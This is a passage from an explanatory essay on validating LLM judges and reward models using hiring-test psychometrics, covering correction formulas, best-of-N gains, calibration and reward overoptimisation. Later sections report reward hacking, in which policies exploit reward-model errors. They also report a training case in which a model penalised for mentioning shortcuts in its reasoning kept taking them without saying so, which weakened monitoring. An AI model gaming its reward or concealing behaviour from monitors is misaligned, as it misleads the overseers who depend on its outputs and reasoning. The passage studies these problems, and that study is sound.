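All the edits concern a single construct, so the results don't show how often judges would notice a wrong dose or a missing warning. The sentences were all in English, and most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may do better. S covers only changes in formatting, formality and word order, not changes in length or other changes that shouldn't affect a verdict on accuracy, such as a change of dialect.

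Chen and colleagues regard their R as a lower bound because some judges may have detected a change without having a fine enough scale to show it. GLM-4.7-Flash's scores, for example, allowed only two usable cut-offs. But random variation can also change a verdict and make a judge look more sensitive than it is. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored a sentence, it gave the same score only 41% of the time.

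The health company can run its own version of the test by taking 100 answers that doctors have approved and making three copies of each: one with a dose ten times too high, one without the advice to call an ambulance, and one with only the wording changed. Doctors would confirm which edits made the answers worse. The company should then calculate R separately for each type of mistake, because a judge that detects every wrong dose but never detects the missing ambulance advice would still have an average R of 0.5.

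## Do decisions based on a judge's scores turn out well?

A judge can detect wrong doses and missing warnings and still lead the health company to poor decisions. To find out, the company needs a criterion study, which compares the judge's scores with the outcome it cares about. It can choose between a predictive and a concurrent study, like the hospital hiring nurses.

In a predictive study, the company would score new answers, show them to users regardless of their scores, and then either ask doctors to rate them or find out what the users did next. In a concurrent study, it would score answers from its logs that doctors have already rated. The concurrent study is quicker, but if the company has been using the judge to block bad answers, the logs will contain few answers with low scores.

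### Correcting a low correlation

Suppose the company runs the concurrent study and finds a correlation of 0.30 between the judge's scores and doctors' ratings. This figure may be too low for two reasons, and psychologists have a formula to correct for each.

The first is that random error in the doctors' ratings weakens the correlation, which psychologists call attenuation. Unlike the adjustment to the accuracy and clarity scores earlier, the usual correction in hiring covers only errors in the criterion, because an employer has to make decisions with the test as it is:

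corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion).

If two doctors' ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.60, the company's 0.30 becomes 0.30/√0.60, or about 0.39.

The second is range restriction. The judge's scores vary less among the answers that users saw than among all the answers the assistant wrote, because the company blocked the low-scoring ones. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 1.8 points for all answers and 1.2 points for those in the logs. The ratio of the two, U, is 1.5, and the correction is

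corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

For an observed correlation of 0.30, this gives 0.45/√1.1125, or about 0.43. The formula assumes that doctors' ratings rise steadily with the judge's scores and are equally scattered at every score. If the company applies both corrections, starting with the one for reliability, the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.53.

### How psychologists overcorrected

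In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of how well different hiring methods predict job performance, using correlations corrected in both ways. Other researchers have cited it thousands of times. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of the estimates were much too high:

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
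|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes came from newer data, but many came from the range restriction correction. Few studies report how widely applicants' scores vary, so researchers had averaged U across the studies that did and applied that average to the rest. The studies that reported this variation were mostly predictive, while about 80% of all the studies were concurrent.

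The correction can be much larger when an employer hires on the test itself than when it hires in some other way. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants, and a correlation of 0.30 should be corrected to about 0.46. In a concurrent study, the employer hired people in some other way, such as by interview, and tested them later. Even if interview and test scores correlate at 0.50, hiring the top half of interviewees leaves the standard deviation of test scores at about 92% of its original value, and the same correlation of 0.30 should be corrected to only about 0.32.

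Other psychologists objected that the revision assumed that restriction in concurrent studies was small, instead of measuring it. They pointed to a large set of US government studies in which current employees' scores varied much less than those of the working population. They also noted that concurrent and predictive studies had produced similar correlations, which would be odd if only predictive studies had much restriction. Making no correction amounts to assuming that there was no restriction (U = 1).

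Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, accept that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies but think it rarely does. They argue that it matters only when the new test correlates above 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They recommend correcting for restriction when the two standard deviations are known, and otherwise telling the client that the uncorrected figure is probably too low. The true figure for cognitive tests is still disputed, but an error in U can change a conclusion that a whole field relies on.

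The correction for unreliable ratings can also mislead. Foster and colleagues argued in 2024 that only about a quarter of the variance in job performance ratings reflects the person being rated. Eight common selection tests explain 16.4% of the variance in ratings, which would be about 66% of the variance that reflects the person. Ozkum tested this reasoning on simulated data in *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?* With slightly different assumptions, the same calculation suggested that the tests explained 56% of the variance that reflects the person, but measuring it directly gave 9.8%. The calculation fails because it assumes that the tests don't predict anything else in the ratings, such as raters' personal tastes. The 9.8% depends on how Ozkum built the simulation, so it is weak evidence about real tests.

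A judge could easily violate that assumption. If the doctor who rates the answers also helped write the judge's prompt, the judge may share some of that doctor's idiosyncrasies. These shared idiosyncrasies raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it again because it treats them as random error. Schoen (2023) goes further in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* and calls the use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice".

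The company should therefore report the uncorrected 0.30 first and, next to it, any corrected figure with the reliability and U used to calculate it. If it has several believable reliability estimates, the cautious choice is the highest, because a lower reliability produces a larger correction. It can avoid the range correction by sending doctors some of the blocked answers.

Developers who test judges on public datasets often have the opposite problem, because the answers vary more than those the judge will choose between in use. In Landesberg's study of best-of-four choices, GPT-5's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 when all the answers came from competent models. It rose to 0.82 when he added answers that a model had written badly on purpose, although the judge was no better at telling the competent answers apart. The range formula can also estimate how much lower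 the correlation will be when scores vary less. If a judge has a correlation of 0.60 on a test set where its scores vary twice as much as they will in use, U is 0.5, and the company should expect a correlation of about 0.35.

### Why each use needs its own coefficient

Even a perfectly corrected correlation applies to only one kind of decision. Hough and Oswald argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that the size of a validity coefficient depends heavily on how closely what is measured matches what is predicted. In their example, a test of interpersonal judgment for medical school applicants predicted performance at schools that focus on patient care but not at those that focus on basic science.

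The health company wants to use the judge's scores to rank models, decide whether a model is good enough to release, and choose among four answers to a question. To check the rankings, it should compare models' average scores with their average ratings from doctors. For release decisions, it should compare the share of answers the judge passes with the share doctors pass. For choosing among answers, it needs the correlation between the judge's scores and doctors' ratings among answers to the same question. Using the scores as a training reward requires further evidence.

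The overall correlation is a weighted sum of two others, one between questions and one among answers to the same question:

overall r = r between × √(B₁B₂) + r within × √(W₁W₂).

B₁ is the share of variance in the judge's scores that lies between prompts, and W₁ is the share within prompts. B₂ and W₂ are the same shares for the reference scores. In Landesberg's study, two of the four answers to each prompt came from the same Llama 70B model with the same instructions, one came from that model with different instructions, and one came from a larger Llama model. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores (B₁) and 81% of the variance in the reference scores (B₂).

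The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributed only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall 0.47. The other 0.41 came from differences between prompts. A judge whose scores were unrelated to which of the four answers was best could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41, and a developer who saw only that number might have thought the judge nearly as good as GPT-5.

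### How much best-of-N gains

The within-prompt correlation also predicts how much a company will gain by choosing the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the quality of answers to one question has a standard deviation of σ, and the judge's scores correlate with quality at ρ among those answers. If both are roughly normally distributed, an answer whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality of ρσz above average. The highest of N scores is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on N. The expected gain over picking an answer at random is therefore

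gain = ρ × σ × m.

The value of m is about 0.56 for two answers, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16. Suppose the quality of the health assistant's answers to one question has a standard deviation of 1 point out of 10, and the judge's within-prompt correlation is 0.27. Choosing the answer it scores highest out of four then raises quality by 0.27 × 1 × 1.03, or about 0.28 points, compared with 1.03 points for a perfect judge. Generating 16 answers instead of four would increase the gain to 0.48 points. Using a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.60 would increase it to 0.62 points with four answers.

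A company that used the overall figures instead would greatly overestimate the gain. If 81% of the variance in quality lies between questions, a standard deviation of 1 point within questions corresponds to about 2.3 points overall. Multiplying that by the overall correlation of 0.47 and by 1.03 gives an expected gain of 1.1 points, which is more than a perfect judge could achieve.

The formula also implies that the share of the possible gain a judge recovers should equal its within-prompt correlation. Landesberg doesn't use this formula, but his results for five other judges on 500 of the prompts fit it well:

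| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5 recovered 21% in the main study, somewhat less than one would expect from its within-prompt correlation. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice. In a small pilot where one model wrote all four answers, as the health assistant would, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but the judge recovered only 2%. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the 2% could easily be a fluke, but the result is still a good reason to use the formula for planning and then measure the gain directly.

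Ties are one reason a judge can fall short. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible gain it recovered rose from 21% to 61%. These pairs included some easy ones, and the improvement didn't carry over to a full tournament among four answers. In the tournament, direct comparisons recovered less of the possible gain than separate scores, both for GPT-4.1 mini (12% against 26%, on 100 prompts) and for GPT-5 (69% against 80%, on 40 prompts), and used more than twice as many tokens.

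The company could also send a question to a doctor when the judge is unsure of its scores. In Landesberg's tests, asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score and sending the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals to a stronger source captured 26% of the possible benefit. Choosing prompts by how close the top two scores were captured 5%, hardly better than choosing at random, because the top scores nearly always tied. The confidence intervals were too narrow and covered only 74% of the reference scores.

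### Right order, wrong scale

Correlation doesn't measure how harsh or lenient a judge is, so a judge that ranks answers well may still be wrong about how many are good enough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 4,501 human ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks with the scores from 33 judge setups, which combined models from six families with different prompts and training. The raters were US workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation, and they used a nine-point scale on which 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use without edits.

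All 33 setups ordered responses to the same task better than chance. On pairs that workers rated differently, 25 setups agreed with the workers' order at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half right. The best setup reached 65.8%, which isn't very impressive, since a simple model that used only the words in the response reached 64.3%.

Workers rated 61.1% of responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave almost every response the same score. Opus and one fine-tuned judge were about equally good at ordering responses (59.5% and 59.6%), but their average scores differed by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Someone using Opus's scores would conclude that AI does acceptable work on most tasks in 0.3% of occupations, compared with 68.7% based on the workers' ratings.

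Checking the average score isn't enough either. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its scores bunched just above the cut-off, so it accepted 78.4% of responses.

The best judge for one purpose can be worse for another. The researchers changed one fine-tuned judge from scoring each response separately to scoring all the responses to a task together, with some examples in the prompt. Its correlation with workers' ratings of individual responses rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but its correlation with the average ratings of occupations fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The same reversal appeared with different tasks and workers, under criteria the researchers had set in advance. When the judge scored responses together, its scores mostly reflected their rank within the set, so they indicated less about the quality of the whole set. A company could reasonably use the new version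 for best-of-N selection and the old one for comparing occupations.

Only one worker rated each response, so Lyu and Thompson can't tell whether the worker or the judge was wrong in a given disagreement. The occupation averages are also very unreliable, so the correlations of 0.25 and 0.09 are hard to interpret as measures of accuracy. But random errors by workers can't explain a gap as large as the one between 3% and 61%.

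### Calibrating scores to outcomes

If the judge's scale is wrong, the company can calibrate it. It collects doctors' verdicts on a sample of answers and works out what each score means in practice. Suppose doctors rate 100 answers at each score and find this:

| Judge's score | Acceptable to doctors | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 66% | 63% |
| 8 | 60% | 63% |
| 9 | 85% | 85% |

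Isotonic calibration, a common method, requires that a higher score never means a lower chance of being acceptable. Answers with a score of 8 were acceptable slightly less often than those with a 7, so the method pools the two groups. If a new model's answers are 20% sixes, 30% sevens, 30% eights and 20% nines, the company would estimate that about 63% are acceptable. If it had counted every score of 7 or more as acceptable, it would have estimated 80%.

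Calibration that uses only the judge's score can't help the judge choose between answers, because it never puts a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. Landesberg tested calibration methods from earlier work with Manjari Narayan on comparing the average quality of models. Across five judges, isotonic calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the share of the possible best-of-four gain that the judges recovered. Adding answer length to the calibration raised the overall correlation by 38% and the recovered share by 2.6 percentage points, mostly by breaking ties, but it also made the judge prefer the worse of two answers more often.

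The company has to calibrate the number it plans to report. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated scores to predict workers' average ratings, the bias in the average almost disappeared. But the predicted ratings clustered around the average and too few reached 7, so the estimated share of acceptable responses was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the typical judge. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced this error to 0.1 points or less.

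The researchers got about the same accuracy as in that last result without a judge, by assuming that workers would accept the same share of responses as they had on other tasks. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Part of the remaining variance must come from inconsistency among workers, but with one rating per response, that inconsistency can't be estimated well enough to correct for it. When the researchers combined judge scores with a smaller set of workers' ratings, the estimates were at best slightly more precise than with the ratings alone. Scores that explain 8.5% of the variance can add at most about as much precision as collecting 9% more ratings.

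Calibration can also stop working when the model changes, so the company should have doctors rate a sample from each new model before relying on the old table.

### Testing the decision itself

Landesberg's reference scores and the workers' ratings are both judgments of an answer's quality, and neither study followed what happened after someone used an answer. The health company could study this with a randomised trial. The assistant would show half its users the judge's choice among four answers, and the other half one of the four at random. The company would then compare how the two groups fared, for example by asking users a week later whether they had got the care they needed.

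Such a trial needs about 800 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.28-point improvement on a ten-point outcome scale, if outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 points. Doctors could instead rate both the judge's choice and a random answer to the same question. This would test something narrower, but it would need far fewer cases because it removes the differences between questions. For possible emergencies, the company should rely on the doctors' ratings alone, because showing someone a random answer could be dangerous.

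## Does a reward model's test accuracy predict what training on it produces?

Suppose the health company now wants to train its assistant on scores instead of using them to pick among finished answers. It collects 50,000 pairs of answers that doctors have compared, trains a reward model on most of them and tests it on the rest. In 80% of the test pairs, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the doctors preferred. The company wants to know whether training the assistant on this reward model will improve its advice.

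In hiring terms, the 80% is the predictor and the quality of the trained assistant is the criterion. Testing whether one predicts the other is expensive because researchers have to train a policy on each of many reward models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the results are noisy and depend on choices such as the training algorithm and amount of computing power, so a bad policy doesn't always mean a bad reward model.

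### The early studies

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, came out in 2024. Each of its 2,985 prompts has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared scores like these with people's opinions of the trained policies. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and entered them in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 1216 on the site's chess-style scale. The worst, trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters), scored 1172, which means that users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama scored 1178, and four of the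 nine reward models brought no improvement over it.

Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce slightly worse policies. The researchers' own best measures, led by accuracy on a large set of human votes, correlated with the outcome at 0.77. But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers tried many measures, so the best ones probably did well partly by chance. They also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the reward model labels a fixed set of answers once, before training starts. The reward model never scores new answers from the policy during training, so the policy has little chance to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

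In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did let the policy try new answers, but judged them with a reward model instead of human votes. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with results from best-of-N and at 0.64 with results from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still perform quite differently.

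### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, and leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%.

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N performance well. In a test of 113 reward models, each model chose among 16 answers to each question from seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on these tasks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is expected because both the benchmark and best-of-N require a reward model to pick from existing answers, and the gain from picking depends directly on how well the model ranks them.

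The researchers then used PPO to train policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The least accurate reward models produced weaker policies, but above a fairly modest level, extra accuracy made little difference. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

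Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They had been built from a different version of the model than the policy had, even though both versions came from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Performance also dropped when a reward model had been trained on different prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. They advise developers to build their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the top scorer.

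Even the good results may overstate how good the reward models are. For each model, the researchers reported the best policy from any stage of training under several settings, so a policy that improved and then got worse would still count as a success. A company can only pick the best stage if it has another way to measure quality.

### Similar scores, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that had nearly the same accuracy but produced very different results in training. Both models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, write out their reasons before choosing an answer, much as LLM judges do. They scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2 with pairs of answers. The researchers used each to train the same policy under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in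 both runs. But on independent tests of coding, science, instruction following and general questions, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The researchers think the cause was that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments may learn to write bullet points. On the three benchmarks, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

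Across all the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counted a choice only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This result is promising, but Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. It also comes from only a handful of reward models, two of which the researchers had trained to give matching reasons. Range restriction makes accuracy look like a worse predictor, because the reward models all scored between about 73% and 76% on one of the benchmarks. However, a developer choosing among the leading reward models faces a narrow range too.

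Accuracy can also predict poorly when reward models differ more widely in accuracy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, chose 13 reward models with very different RewardBench 2 scores and used them to train four small language models. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. As in many of these studies, "true reward" meant the score from a separate reward model that the researchers did not use for training.

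Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. Rankings on their benchmark correlated at 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival datasets. It is hard to accept their description of the benchmark as "a faithful predictor", because they compared only six reward models, and with six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The policy also had only half a billion parameters, and an LLM judge supplied the criterion.

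### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. In the usual algorithms, the policy writes several answers to a question, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average. Suppose the health assistant writes four answers and the reward model scores them 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 and 5.04, ranking them exactly as doctors would. Its accuracy is perfect, but training will hardly change the policy because the scores are so close.

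Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives very similar scores to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They call the variance of these scores the reward variance. The time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score.

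Multiplying all the scores by ten won't necessarily help, because a reward model may use most of its scale to separate good answers from terrible ones that the policy never writes, leaving only small differences between the answers it does write. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, divide each score by the spread among answers to the same question, which should reduce the problem. But Razin and colleagues say their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

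They tested the theory by training a small policy with six reward models, after putting all the scores on the same scale. Another reward model again supplied the true reward. Five of the six had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The researchers built the sixth by taking the true reward and shrinking the differences between answers without changing their order. Here are four of the six:

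| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

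High reward variance doesn't help without accuracy either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but without a matching gain in the true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between starting policies. A single leaderboard can't show this, because it gives each reward model one rank regardless of which policy a developer plans to train.

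Shang and colleagues found another reason why accuracy predicts badly, which is that some errors do no harm. If a reward model gives a low score to an answer that deserves an even lower one, training avoids the answer either way. An error can even help. Suppose the assistant gives a vague but acceptable answer 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and that their true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplest version of their theory, the push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage over the average:

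vague answer: 0.30 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.372

excellent answer: 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) = 0.014

The push towards the vague answer is about 26 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one, so the policy may settle on the vague answer and take a very long time to find the excellent one. If the reward model wrongly scores the vague answer at −1, which an accuracy test would count as a mistake, that push disappears and the policy moves directly towards the excellent answer.

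The researchers therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results was still below 0.4.

### When the policy adapts to the test

Even when a reward model has good accuracy and enough variance, only some of the increase in the policy's scores comes from better answers. The rest comes from answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and as training continues, this part can outgrow the part that comes from better answers, which researchers call overoptimisation. The problem is rarely as severe with hiring tests.

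Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked how the large model scored the policies' answers.

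They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. It starts at zero and grows during training. If d is its square root, the true reward R, measured from the starting policy, followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

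Here α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β reflects how much the reward model's mistakes lower the reward later. Both depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. The researchers fitted the best-of-N curve to data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

To see what the second curve implies, take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4:

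| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 196 | −0.78 |

The true reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1, here at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5. By d = 8 the policy has lost a quarter of its peak gain, and soon after d = 12 it is worse than when it started. The score it is training on keeps rising throughout, roughly in line with d. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers usually watch, the training reward and the KL divergence, do not show this decline.

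The curves also help explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N better than it predicts training. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so its square root, d, is only about 1.4 when choosing among 16 answers. Values of d aren't strictly comparable between the two methods, because d grows at different rates as each method optimizes. But best-of-N can only return an answer that the original model wrote, and a benchmark may well contain similar answers.

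Best-of-N can also go wrong if N is large. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the large model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the large model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the large model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The "true" reward in this study is only the large model's score, and the researchers note that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

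Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods like DPO, which can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The criterion was GPT-4's preferences, so neither this study nor the earlier one tracked a decline in human ratings. The general shape is believable, but a company can't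 look up α and β for its own reward model, so it can't calculate in advance when to stop training.

### Faking and coaching in hiring

Employers have some experience with people adapting to a test. An applicant who reads "I always finish what I start" on a personality test can guess which answer the employer wants. Exaggerated answers can change how applicants rank because some people exaggerate more than others.

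Suppose 20% of applicants exaggerate enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation, and their exaggeration is unrelated to how well they would do the job. If the employer hires the top 10%, about 55% of those hired will be exaggerators. Yet a correlation of 0.25 between honest scores and job performance would fall only to about 0.23, a drop that would barely show up in an ordinary validity study.

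Coaching is harder to classify because it can improve the ability as well as the score. A nurse who practises with recorded calls may get better at recognising strokes, or may only learn that the longest answer option is usually right. Training a policy on a reward model both improves its responses and teaches it patterns that only raise the score.

But applicants take a test once or twice and rarely learn how they scored on each question, whereas a policy learns from a score for every answer. The policy can learn what scores well without understanding the test or intending to deceive anyone.

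A concurrent study of a hiring test can miss faking because it tests current employees, who have little reason to exaggerate. A predictive study gives better evidence because it tests applicants, who do have a reason. A reward model's accuracy on answers written before training is like the result of a concurrent study, because those answers came from a policy that hadn't yet adapted to the reward model.

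### When an indicator loses its meaning

Training can also make developers' measures of bad behaviour unreliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would have thought the training was working.

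The written reasoning was better evidence of whether the model was taking shortcuts before the penalty than after it. Training with the penalty made the model less likely to write about shortcuts, which is easier than not taking them. If a validity study of the monitoring had been done before this run, its findings would have been correct at the time but misleading afterwards. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

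The stricter score in Lai and colleagues' study could have the same problem. They propose training reward models to give reasons that match a reference, and policies trained with these models did better than those trained with ordinary ones (an average of 61.7 against 59.4 for the larger pair). There is no sign of the problem so far, but if developers train hard enough for matching reasons, a reward model could learn to write good reasons for verdicts it reaches in some other way, and the score would no longer predict much.

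Replacing the reward model during training doesn't remove the danger if no one checks the new one independently. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that policies and the models that evaluate them may adapt to each other as they develop together, while performance by independent standards stalls or falls.

### Evidence from the training run itself

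A test before training can still rule out bad reward models. The company should reject one that often disagrees with doctors or gives nearly the same score to all of the assistant's usual answers. It should run this test on answers from the policy it plans to train, and repeat it if it switches policies.

Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on answers from the starting model didn't consistently improve predictions of training outcomes. For PPO, the best predictor was whether a reward model could tell very good answers from middling ones. A starting model may write few very good answers, and the model will write more of them as it improves, so the most relevant answers may not exist until training is under way.

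So the company has to collect evidence during training. It could periodically have the current policy and the starting model answer the same 200 questions, including many emergencies, and ask doctors to rate both answers without knowing which is which. If the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the company will have about an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.3 points. If the reward keeps rising while the doctors' ratings level off or fall, the company should stop training and go back to an earlier version.

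Doctors should also rank several of the current policy's answers to the same question, so that the company can recalculate the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on them. Accuracy may have dropped because training has moved the policy toward answers that the reward model misjudges, and variance may have dropped because the answers have become so similar that they get nearly the same score.

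The checks can be fairly widely spaced. In the invented example, the true reward stays within 0.1 of its peak from d = 4 to d = 6, so the company doesn't need to find the exact best moment to stop. Scheduling checks by distance makes more sense than scheduling them by date, since a policy that has hardly moved needs little new evidence. Any change to the reward model or the training prompts should also trigger a check.

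The new rankings can also be used to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the possible gain by assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under these assumptions, retraining k times over a total distance d adds βd log k to the true reward. In the example, one run to d = 8 gives 1.35, while four runs of d = 2, each with a fresh reward model, give 4 × 1.45, or about 5.8. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because they didn't test these assumptions and expect the formula to fail over short distances. Still, the estimate suggests that labels collected between rounds could be worth much more than the same number collected at the start.

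The company should use separate rankings for retraining and for checking. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that when people's approval is both the reward and the test, the two tend to fail together. If the doctors who label the training pairs like a reassuring tone, the policy will become more reassuring, and the same doctors will report that it has improved. For the final check before release, the company should use new questions and different doctors and, where possible, look at what patients did after reading the answers.

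## Whom do the errors of judges and reward models disadvantage?

A judge can agree with doctors on 90% of the health assistant's answers and still make most of its mistakes on questions from the same few groups of people, which the overall figure would not show. Hiring tests raise the same problem, and since the 1970s American agencies have used a simple calculation to decide which tests need a closer look.

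### The four-fifths rule

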